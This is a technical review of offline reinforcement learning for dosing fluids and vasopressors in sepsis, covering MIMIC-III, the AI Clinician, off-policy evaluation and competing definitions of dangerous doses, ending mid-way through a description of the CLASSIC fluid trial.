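# Safe reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment: keeping learned dosing policies away from dangerous actions

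## How a computer learns to dose fluids and vasopressors from hospital records

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment use hospital records to derive rules for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They then try to keep those rules from recommending doses that doctors consider dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from sequences of decisions and their outcomes which decision in each situation leads to the best long-term result. Offline reinforcement learning uses only past records, with no new trials on patients. The program produces a policy, a rule that gives a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. It is harder to tell whether a safety constraint protects patients than whether the policy obeys it. A policy can violate a constraint less often without making patients safer, because the constraint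 may not correspond to a real danger or patients may be harmed in some other way.

### Sepsis and its two main treatments

The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), an international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and reports about 49 million cases a year. Doctors grade the organ dysfunction with the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, where higher is worse. Studies of hospital records usually count a patient as septic if doctors took cultures and gave antibiotics, which suggests they suspected an infection, and the SOFA score reached 2. These criteria follow *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016).

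Septic shock is the most dangerous form of sepsis. Empendium's *Definitions and criteria for the diagnosis of sepsis and septic shock* defines it as sepsis in which, despite adequate fluid, the patient needs a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels) to keep mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 mm Hg or above and has a blood lactate level over 2 mmol/L. Lactate rises when tissue runs short of oxygen. More than 10% of patients with sepsis and more than 40% of those in septic shock die in hospital, according to The Hospitalist.

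Blood pressure falls in sepsis because the blood vessels widen and leak fluid. Intravenous fluid adds volume, and vasopressors narrow the vessels. Too little of either leaves the pressure low and the organs short of oxygen. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, while an excessive vasopressor dose strains the heart and can narrow the vessels so far that the gut, fingers and toes lose their blood supply. An abrupt change in vasopressor dose can also cause high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, *ICU-Sepsis*, 2024).

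Guidelines set the broad order of treatment but don't settle how much a particular patient needs. NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2026 guideline puts fluids before vasopressors. ICU Management & Practice (2026) reports that norepinephrine remains the first vasopressor to use, though doctors now start it earlier. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions that decades of research had left open: how much fluid an individual needs, when to start vasopressors, how to balance the two, and which blood pressure to aim for. Doctors therefore differ widely in what they give. This variation is useful for a learning program because similar patients received different doses, so their outcomes can be compared.

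### The learning problem, step by step

A patient's *state* is a description of their condition at one moment. For a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure has dropped, it includes her age, heart rate, blood pressure, lactate, kidney and liver tests, SOFA score, and whether she is on a ventilator. Most of this work uses close to 50 such numbers. The program divides her stay into four-hour windows and averages or adds up the measurements in each. These windows are coarse, since nurses may adjust a vasopressor many times in four hours. Komorowski and colleagues defend the interval as a first compromise between the data available and the ability to follow acute changes.

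In each window the policy chooses an *action*, one cell of a five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor doses. Researchers set the dose levels from the records. Level 0 means no drug, and levels 1 to 4 divide the doses patients received into four groups of equal size. The table gives the levels for the AI Clinician, the best-known system of this kind.

| Level | Fluid over 4 hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose in the 4 hours (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
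|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 2 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 3 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 4 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The top levels have no upper limit, so six hundred millilitres and three litres of fluid count as the same action, although doctors would regard them as different treatments. The AI Clinician converted a level back into a dose by taking the median of the doses in it.

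The *reward* is a numerical score for what happened. In the simplest design, it is zero until the stay ends, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not. *Transition probabilities* describe how patients move from state to state under each action, and the program can estimate them by counting. If 40 patients in one state received a certain dose and 10 were in a second state four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares the transition probability to a prognosis.

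What the program needs is a value for every pairing of state and action, the *Q-value*. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the patient in state s receives dose a now and the best available dose in every window after that. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The Q-values of neighbouring windows must fit together: the value of a dose now equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best dose in the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and Q-learning uses it as a correction rule. For each recorded step, from state s with dose a to next state s′ with reward r, the program makes the update

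Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that each update corrects, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state.

Suppose survival earns +100 and death −100, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and that fluid level 2 with vasopressor level 1 currently has a value of 40 in the woman's state. She received that dose, and four hours later she was in a state whose best action has a value of 60. No reward has arrived yet, so the target is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. That is 19.4 above the old value, and adding a tenth of the gap raises the value to 41.94. Now suppose she dies after her last recorded window, and the value of the dose she received in that window was 70. There is no next state, so the target is −100, the gap is −170, and the value falls to 53. Later passes through the records carry the lower value back to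 earlier windows, so the outcome of a stay eventually affects the values of doses given near its start. When the values settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Researchers can't try such a policy on patients just to see how it performs, so they estimate its performance from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and the doctors' pattern of treatment is called the *clinician policy*, or behaviour policy. A common technique, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight. For each time window, it divides the probability of the recorded dose under the new policy by its probability under the clinician policy, then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. If the new policy gives a certain dose 99% of the time and clinicians gave it 20% of the time, a patient who received it gets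 a factor of about 5 for that window. A patient who received a dose the new policy almost never gives gets a factor near zero and contributes almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is a weighted average of patient outcomes, so it depends mainly on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends.

### MIMIC-III and the AI Clinician

Most of the records come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes data on 38,597 adult patients who were in its intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. The data also cover drugs, fluid intake and output, and dates of death, including deaths after discharge. Researchers anywhere can use the database after taking a course on protecting human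 subjects and signing an agreement, which explains why it is so widely used. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of reinforcement learning in critical care and found that 15 used MIMIC-III or its predecessor. Much of the field's work is therefore based on how a single hospital treated patients many years ago. The successor, MIMIC-IV, is larger, with 94,458 intensive care stays according to *M3*, but it comes from the same hospital.

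In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician. The team used 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions of adults with sepsis, 80% of them for training. Each admission provided up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour windows. A clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 states, each grouping patients in similar condition. The team counted transitions between states, set the reward at +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, and used policy iteration to find the best policy. Policy iteration starts from a random policy, computes its value in every state, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The team did this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the held-out MIMIC-III patients.

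The main claim concerned a second American database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals. Off-policy evaluation estimated the median value of the AI policy at 84.5 and that of the clinicians at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to +100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in that database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. Critics soon disputed the evaluation behind these figures. The team never offered the system for bedside use, and Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Liu and colleagues found no prospective evaluation of any reinforcement learning system in intensive care up to October 2019.

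Komorowski and colleagues included one safeguard in their 2018 work. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so that the policy could choose only among treatments that clinicians gave with some regularity. Later methods made this idea central to their design, but the 2018 version was loose. Doctors had given the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had given it 5% of the time or less. The filter can also keep harmful treatments if they are common. The same team describes the fluid boluses that doctors commonly give to raise blood pressure and urine output as often excessive, with possible harm to long-term organ function and survival.

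### Deep Q-networks and a shared benchmark

Sorting patients into 750 groups loses detail that may matter for their treatment. An earlier paper, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), replaced the table of Q-values with a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the patient's measurements directly and returns a value for each of the 25 actions. The researchers used data from 17,898 MIMIC-III patients and a reward of +15 for survival to discharge, −15 for death and 0 at every step in between. They estimated that the learned policies could cut hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points from a baseline of 13.7%. Because plain Q-networks tend to overestimate values, they used a variant in which one network selects the best next action and a second network supplies its value.

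Both learned policies tended to recommend no fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor. This may be reasonable for a patient who has already had plenty of fluid, but otherwise it reverses the order in the guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors.

Later that year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), the same group, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, added a small reward after every window, positive when SOFA and lactate fell and negative when they rose. A patient whose SOFA score drops by 2 and whose lactate drops by 1 mmol/L earns about 1.8 points, against 15 for surviving. The network's recommendations looked sensible for patients of medium severity, who died least often when doctors had given the dose it recommends. Among the sickest patients, with SOFA scores above 15, outcomes were not best when doctors' doses matched the policy's. Raghu and colleagues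 attributed this to scarce data and advised against relying on the model for these patients. They also warned that their off-policy estimates might be unreliable and that factors missing from the patient description could be distorting the results. These numbers from 2017 and 2018 are dated, but later work kept the grid, the four-hour window and the database.

Each group prepared the data slightly differently, which made results hard to compare. Choudhary and colleagues addressed this by building ICU-Sepsis, a ready-made simulator estimated from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients using the AI Clinician's method. It has 25 actions and 716 states, three of which only mark how an episode ends. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average score is its survival rate. The clinician policy scores 0.78, and the best possible policy scores 0.88.

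A policy that picks doses at random also scores 0.78, because of how the simulator treats rare doses. An action counts as admissible in a state only if it occurs there more than 20 times in the data, and when a policy picks any other action, the simulator substitutes a random admissible one. The designers wanted to avoid inventing outcomes for treatments nobody had tried, which is a sound choice for a benchmark of algorithms. But it means that the simulator penalizes a reckless dose no more than an ordinary one, and the designers state that no one should use ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice.

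### Why high estimated survival can go with a dangerous dose

A survival reward does not directly account for danger. If a sudden jump in vasopressor disturbs a patient's heart rhythm and the patient then recovers, the reward is the same +100 as for an uneventful stay. The reward is also sparse. The program receives one number at the end of a stay, which averages about 13 windows in the ICU-Sepsis data, and has to divide credit and blame among all the doses before it. When the outcome is survival at 90 days, events long after intensive care also affect the reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. The effect of a single harmful dose is therefore hard to detect.

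More frequent rewards, such as those for SOFA and lactate, give the algorithm more feedback to learn from, but they may favor treatments that improve short-term measurements and reduce later survival. Komorowski and colleagues rewarded only survival for this reason, citing trials in which treatments that improved measurements such as blood pressure or oxygenation were associated with worse survival later.

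Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, computed the exact range of survival rates that a policy can achieve in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, which is 63.3% to 87.5%. He then trained a neural network to maximize survival alone, and it reached the upper limit. Its choices depended mostly on the fluid dose of the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4% of states. A doctor would want to know why the patient's condition had so little influence. In 20.4% of states the network chose maximum fluid with no vasopressor. Gross ran a safety check during training, but it only replaced actions that fell short of the best survival and had no rule about hazardous doses.

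Rare actions are a second source of error, because their values are estimated from few patients. If a dose leads to survival 70% of the time, its true value is 40 on the scale from −100 to +100. But if only five patients in a given state received it, there is a 17% chance that all five survived, which would give it an estimated value of 100. With 20 patients, the chance that all survived is below one in a thousand. There are hundreds of states with up to 25 actions each, so some overestimates of this kind are almost certain, and the maximum in the Q-learning update tends to select them. The update also carries the error back to earlier actions. If one action in the woman's next state had been overestimated at 95 when the best true value was 60, the value of her earlier dose would have risen to 45.4 instead of 41.9.

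Choudhary and colleagues saw a similar effect when they lowered their threshold from 20 occurrences to 5, the number the AI Clinician uses. The best policy's survival rate rose from 88% to 96%, in a population where 77% of the real patients survived. Its average episode grew to 24.8 windows, nearly twice the length in the data. They suspect that the policy exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. Consistent with this, results varied more under the lower threshold when they removed actions at random. The extra eight points of survival are almost certainly an artefact, and they come from the doses with the least data in the records.

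Confounding would remain even with unlimited data. Sicker patients receive more treatment, and if the record lacks the signs the doctor saw at the bedside, the treatment appears to cause harm that the illness caused. Imagine 100 patients who look identical in the database. Half have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that nobody recorded. Doctors give vasopressors to 40 of these 50, and 24 of the 40 survive, compared with 5 of the 10 who are not given the drug. Of the 50 with normal skin, 10 receive vasopressors and 9 of them survive, compared with 32 of the 40 who do not. The drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups. But in the pooled record, 66% of treated patients survive compared with 74% of untreated patients, so a program that maximises survival will learn to withhold the drug.

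The AI Clinician's team knew of this problem. They excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because the data would otherwise have treated stopping vasopressors in a dying patient as a dosing decision with a fatal result. They also argued in 2019 that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led the policy to recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That argument addresses a strong overall bias, but an unrecorded sign may still have pushed the policy towards too much or too little treatment in particular states. Such a wrong dose can look well supported by the data because doctors gave it often.

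## What makes a dose dangerous: the definitions in use

Researchers can't count on a learning program to discover dangerous doses from hospital records, because a harmful dose can look well supported if doctors gave it often. They have to define the dangers themselves, and they do so in four ways. Some forbid doses that are wrong for the patient's present condition, such as a large volume of fluid for someone who already carries too much. Some limit how much a dose may change from one time window to the next. Others name a physical state to avoid, such as very high lactate, whatever doses lead to it. Others count departures from a treatment guideline. The same recommendation can pass under one definition and fail under another, so a report of "fewer unsafe actions" means little unless readers know which definition the researchers used.

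### Doses that are wrong for the patient's condition

Four years after the AI Clinician appeared, members of its team published a list of doses it should avoid in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They described four hazardous scenarios, which cover too little and too much of each drug, and counted how often patients were at risk and how often doctors gave the hazardous dose across 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is. Scenario D also uses the cumulative fluid balance, the total fluid a patient has received minus the total lost. Pressures are in mm Hg.

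| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | Decision points at risk | Doctors gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low pressure left untreated | MAP below 55 | no vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 (2.9%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B: too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: too little fluid | MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | no fluid | 661 (0.06%) | 356 (53.8%) |
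| D: fluid overload | MAP 75 or above, balance above 10 L, CVP 15 or above | fluid above 240 mL/hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The excessive pressure in scenario B can cause bleeding and stroke. The patient in scenario C probably needs fluid and gets none, while the patient in scenario D almost certainly has enough. The dose limits in B and D are high. In the AI Clinician's 2018 grid, the top levels began at 0.45 µg/kg/min of vasopressor and about 130 mL of fluid an hour, so many doses that counted as "maximum" there would break neither rule.

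Doctors took one of the four hazardous actions at about 2.2% of all decision points, and roughly 70% of those cases were scenario A, leaving severe low pressure untreated. A policy could therefore lower its total substantially by treating low pressure more often, even if it overloaded patients with fluid as much as before. The rates also depend on the denominator, since doctors left severe low pressure untreated 53.7% of the time when it occurred, but this was 1.6% of all decisions.

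A rate above 50% is hard to reconcile with the action being plainly dangerous. Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict from patients' measurements when doctors would make these hazardous decisions. In scenario A, doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure alone when the patient had a low SOFA score and low lactate and was not sedated. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. In scenario B, hazardous doses were associated with high SOFA scores. They guess that these very sick patients had needed a lot of vasopressor early on, and that staff may have left the dose high by mistake.

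### From a hazard to a threshold

The project began when the safety researcher Yan Jia noticed that the AI Clinician had no hard rule against obviously dangerous decisions, according to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers. The post compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Clinicians on the team then identified extreme underdosing and overdosing as such decisions. They reasoned that although nobody may know the ideal dose for a given patient, doctors widely agree that more fluid harms a patient who is already overloaded and that very low blood pressure needs treatment.

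The team turned that agreement into rules by following AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The first two stages produce the rules. Engineers start from a harm that the whole system could cause and ask how the learned component could contribute to it. They write a requirement that would hold for any technology, then translate it into something they can measure in the model's output. In one of the guidance's examples, the requirement that a car identify pedestrians near a crossing becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around each person be at most 10% too large in any dimension. In sepsis, the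 hazard of untreated low blood pressure becomes a ban on one combination of doses when MAP is below 55.

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. A doctor who worries about low blood pressure also considers how long it has lasted, what is normal for this patient and whether the reading is believable, but Scenario A contains a single pressure value.

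Under AMLAS, developers should also validate the translated requirements, usually through expert review or simulation of a system that obeys them. Festor and colleagues had no simulator good enough to explore safety limits in sepsis and no expert consensus, so they relied on the literature and several rounds of revision by clinicians. Expert review is a reasonable way to choose hazards, but it is weak evidence for exact numbers. The AMLAS argument assumes that the system-level safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to a separate process. Readers can use it to trace each threshold to a hazard, but it doesn't show that harm begins at 55 mm Hg or at 10 litres. Festor and colleagues concede that their choice of scenarios may look arbitrary. They repeated their comparison of the AI Clinician with doctors over a range of pressure thresholds because doctors have no agreed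 cut-off for low or high pressure.

AMLAS is also difficult to apply here because its designers had mainly supervised learning in mind, where a model learns from labelled examples and a tester can mark each answer right or wrong. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that safe behaviour is hard to define for a single state-action pair, so testers should examine whole sequences. In their example, a delivery vehicle may pass through a hazardous zone but may not spend more than 20 time steps in one. The sepsis scenarios are used to judge one decision at a time, and only scenario D reflects accumulated exposure, because the fluid balance adds up earlier doses.

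### One patient under the fluid-overload rule

A hypothetical man is on his fifth day of treatment for septic shock. His MAP is 78, his CVP is 17, and he has received 11.5 litres more fluid than he has lost. A policy recommends 300 mL of fluid an hour. All four conditions of scenario D hold, so the recommendation counts as dangerous. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Value changed | From | To | Does rule D still forbid the dose? |
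|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | yes |
| Fluid rate | 300 mL/hour | 240 mL/hour | no, the rate must exceed 240 |
| MAP | 78 | 74 | no, MAP must be at least 75 |
| Fluid balance | 11.5 L | 10 L | no, the balance must exceed 10 L |
| CVP | 17 | 14 | no, CVP must be at least 15 |

None of these changes would reassure a doctor much. The man's MAP of 74 is still well above the usual target of 65, so there is no new reason to give him fluid. At 240 mL an hour, he would receive almost 5.8 litres over the next day without a violation. The limit on fluid balance also ignores body size. Ten litres of excess fluid is 20% of a 50 kg patient's weight but only about 8% of a 120 kg patient's.

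Any threshold has this problem to some degree, and requiring four conditions at once makes it worse. But the rule rarely labels a defensible dose dangerous, because the conditions rule out possible reasons for giving more fluid: the patient's blood pressure isn't low, they have already had a lot of fluid, and their veins seem full. Doctors still gave the maximum dose in more than a third of such cases, so either they often overtreat or they had reasons that aren't in the records. Trials of fluid volume offer some evidence about which explanation is more likely.

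### Changes of dose that are too abrupt

A dose that is acceptable in itself can be dangerous as a change from the previous dose. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, identified this hazard using SHARD, a technique for analysing what could go wrong with flows of information. It is descended from a technique that chemical engineers use to analyse flows in a plant.

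The researchers first set out the steps in treatment. A doctor proposes a dose, sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then examined vasopressor treatment using a fixed list of guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Under "omission", they identified the hazard that a patient gets no vasopressor; under "commission", that a patient gets one unnecessarily; and under "late", that a patient gets one too late. They identified three hazards under "incorrect": the wrong vasopressor, a wrong dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. They set "early" aside because research on giving vasopressors earlier was still under way.

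The team then worked backwards through the path to find the causes of each hazard. Their list for a sudden change has 19 entries, including a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error, and a doctor who accepts a sharp change because the computer recommended it. Five concern the model's design: its description of the patient, reward, training loss, settings and training data. The main strength of the method is that it also finds causes outside the algorithm, such as the failed pump and the nurse's error.

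Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose affects the patient quickly. Jia and colleagues list acute low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure and heart attack as possible effects of a sharp drop in dose. A sharp rise can cause high blood pressure, a disturbed heart rhythm, raised pressure inside the skull and fluid in the lungs.

SHARD identifies hazards in words, so Jia and colleagues needed another basis for a numerical limit on dose changes. They note that doctors usually regard norepinephrine doses above 0.5 µg/kg/min as high and rarely go above 1.0. The median doses of the five vasopressor levels in their grid are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. They judged a one-step change of 0.786, from no drug to the top level or back, clearly dangerous and set the limit at 0.75.

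The limit rules out very little else. A jump from level 1 to the top level is 0.746, which is allowed because it is 0.004 below the limit, a margin that would hardly matter to the patient. The limit also allows a policy to go from no drug to level 3 and then to the top level within two windows. The data record only one vasopressor dose per four-hour window, so raising the drug in small steps over three hours can leave the same record as raising it all at once.

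Jia and colleagues allowed such jumps but required the policy's sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". Doctors made at least one jump above 0.75 in 60 of the 2,160 test patients (3%), some of whom may have needed a rapid increase because their blood pressure had collapsed. A network trained in the usual way made such a jump in 35% of the patients. This difference is the best argument for the rule, because it shows that the network had not learned to adjust the drug gradually, as doctors usually do, whatever the exact limit should be.

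### Bodily states to avoid, and departures from guidelines

Other researchers define safety by the patient's resulting condition and don't limit the doses themselves. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a patient simulator from hospital records and counted a simulated sepsis patient as safe while lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets the limit for sepsis at 8.5 mmol/L to avoid restricting the policy too much. A patient with a lactate of 6 mmol/L is therefore safe only under the second definition. Both limits are well above the 2 mmol/L used in the definition of septic shock. Because the risk of death rises progressively with lactate, there is no natural cutoff, and a policy's safety record depends heavily on the limit its designers chose.

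Unlike a list of forbidden doses, a limit on the patient's condition can reflect the combined effect of a sequence of doses. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) checks whether vital signs stay within safe ranges throughout treatment. But this definition can't separate harm done by the treatment from harm done by the infection, since a patient may arrive in hospital with a lactate of 9 before the policy has recommended anything. It also requires a forecast of how the body will respond, which for an untried dose comes from a model.

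Limits of this kind can also be one-sided. For a second group of simulated patients, who have acute low blood pressure, Wang and colleagues give a target MAP of 65 to 80 mm Hg but count all time at 65 or above as safe. A policy that used vasopressors to raise MAP to 110 would get a perfect score on that measure, even though scenario B is meant to prevent this.

Fixed cut-offs don't adjust for what is normal for a patient. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* counts pressure as low if MAP is under 65 or has dropped 20% below the patient's baseline, taken from the two days before surgery. For someone whose usual MAP is 100, anything under 80 is therefore low. This seems closer to how doctors think, but people who arrive already ill with sepsis often have no such baseline on record.

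The remaining definition comes from treatment guidelines, and recent results with language models show how far it can diverge from a list of hazardous doses. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores guideline adherence and hazardous doses separately. Its guideline rules, taken from the 2021 edition of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, are that patients with poor blood flow to the organs should get at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, followed by vasopressors if MAP is still under 65. Its hazardous doses resemble scenarios A and B, with the same pressure cut-offs of 55 and 95.

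| Who chose the doses | Followed the guideline | Extreme underdosing | Extreme overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in MIMIC-IV | 94.76% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model | 96.43% | 1.19% | 2.58% |

The language model followed the guideline more often than the doctors did, but it underdosed about three times as often and overdosed more than thirteen times as often. This is possible because a rule about when to start a vasopressor doesn't prevent a high dose from continuing after blood pressure has recovered. Conversely, a large dose of fluid can be standard care. The fluid rule of 30 mL per kilogram over three hours gives a 70 kg patient 700 mL an hour, nearly three times the limit in scenario D. The two don't conflict, because a newly admitted patient is nowhere near the 10-litre fluid balance in that scenario, but a definition of danger can't rely on the fluid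 rate alone.

### Hard cases

Some patients need doses that the rules classify as dangerous. After a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the brain's arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise the blood pressure far above normal so that enough blood gets through. Traumatic brain injury can also require a high pressure target. Scenario B classifies the highest vasopressor doses as dangerous once MAP passes 95, so a policy that followed it could deprive these patients' brains of blood. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions, but the rule doesn't take diagnosis into account and so applies to these patients too.

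A different problem arises when doctors and families have agreed to stop active treatment for a patient near death, because doctors then leave low blood pressure untreated on purpose. Festor and colleagues excluded these patients, as the AI Clinician's team had in 2018, but expect that some remained. Each one who remained adds to the doctors' count of hazardous decisions in scenario A, so a policy that recommends vasopressors for a dying person appears safer than the doctor who respected the decision to stop treatment.

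The rule may be right and the doctors wrong when urine output is low, which was one of the features associated with hazardous doses in scenario D. Failing kidneys produce little urine, and doctors often respond by giving more fluid. Festor and colleagues regard this practice as common and possibly harmful, since the fluid may not improve blood flow to the kidneys. The records alone don't show whether a doctor departed from the rule out of a habit it was meant to correct or because, as in the brain haemorrhage, the doctor knew something the rule omits.

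The list also omits some dangers. A patient with heart failure and fluid in the lungs may be unable to tolerate a litre of fluid even with a fluid balance of only 3 litres, yet none of the four scenarios classes that dose as dangerous. Festor and colleagues name heart failure, fluid in the lungs or kidneys, and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, as conditions that a fully developed system should cover. These omissions seem more serious than an imprecise threshold, because a policy can follow all four rules and still give too much fluid to the patients least able to tolerate it.

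Both fluid scenarios use CVP, a venous pressure that depends on the heart and the ventilator as well as on how much fluid the vessels contain. Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy for fluid volume but used it because the records contained no better one. About 29,000 decision points had a MAP below 55, but only 661 of them also had a CVP low enough for scenario C. If a weak heart raises the CVP of a patient who is short of fluid, scenario C will not apply, and a policy can withhold fluid without breaking that rule.

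### Whether the rules leave anything to learn

Clinicians' written safety rules do not remove the need for a learning program, because they leave most of the choice of dose open. The decision points at risk in the four scenarios add up to 158,028, or 16% of the total, and the true share is a little lower because some points fall under two scenarios. At the other 84% or more, no rule applies and all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor remain available. Where a rule does apply, it removes only a few. Even for a patient with a MAP above 95 and severe fluid overload, who falls under both B and D, the rules exclude only the top level of each drug, leaving 16 combinations.

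The objection gets stronger as more rules are added. If clinicians added rules for heart failure, fluid in the lungs, brain injury and every other hazard, the result would start to look like a treatment protocol, leaving a program less and less to decide. The four scenarios are much less restrictive than that. For the man with 11.5 litres of excess fluid, scenario D rules out only the highest fluid level and leaves 20 combinations. With his MAP at 78, the rules allow both no treatment at all and the highest dose of vasopressor.

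## Whether the forbidden doses harm patients: evidence from clinical trials

A constraint on a dosing policy can reduce harm only if the doses it forbids are harmful. Randomised trials have tested how much fluid to give in sepsis and which blood pressure to aim for, but they compared treatments most doctors would consider reasonable, whereas the rules forbid extremes. The clearest harm in these trials came from using vasopressors to hold older patients' blood pressure above the usual target, a practice the four scenarios mostly allow.

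### Fluid overload in the body and in hospital records

In sepsis, fluid leaks out of the blood vessels and collects in and around the air sacs of the lungs. It slows the passage of oxygen into the blood, and the patient may need a ventilator. The kidneys can also swell, which raises the pressure inside them because each is enclosed in a stiff capsule, and overfull veins slow the blood leaving them. Urine output then falls, and the patient retains more fluid.

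The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* lists longer ventilation, worsening kidney injury and death as possible results of fluid overload. It attributes most fluid-related harm to volumes far above the standard first 30 mL/kg, for example above 50 mL/kg (3.5 litres for a 70 kg patient). Scenario D applies only once a patient has retained more than 10 litres, so if this is right, much of the harm could occur before the rule takes effect.

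Hospital records show the pattern that this physiology predicts. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) cites nine earlier studies of fluid and outcomes, including one from 2011 that linked both a positive fluid balance and a raised CVP to death in septic shock. Scenario D uses the same two measurements. However, less fluid isn't always better. In a study of 612 American hospitals described in the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received about 1.6 or 6.1 litres.

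Confounding weakens all of these findings, because doctors give more fluid to sicker patients. Fluid balance is also confounded by urine output. Suppose two patients each receive 3 litres of fluid a day. One passes 2.5 litres of urine a day, and the other, whose kidneys are failing, passes 0.3 litres. After four days, ignoring other losses, their balances are 2 litres and 10.8 litres, although their doctors gave them identical doses. If kidney failure kills the second patient, the records will still show a death with a high fluid balance. *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU* concluded that the observational studies had not convincingly controlled for this kind of bias.

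### CLASSIC and CLOVERS

Random assignment removes the bias, because sicker patients are equally likely to end up in either group. Two large trials compared restrictive with more generous fluid treatment. *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022) reports one of them, CLASSIC, which enrolled patients already in intensive care. Those in the restrictive group could receive fluid only to replace losses, correct dehydration, maintain a minimum daily intake or treat severe signs of poor circulation. The Bottom Line's *Classic Trial*, a review on a critical care website, lists these signs: lactate above 4 mmol/L, MAP below 50, mottled skin spreading beyond the kneecap, or almost no urine in the first two hours. For any of these, doctors could give 250 to 500 mL and then reassessed the patient.

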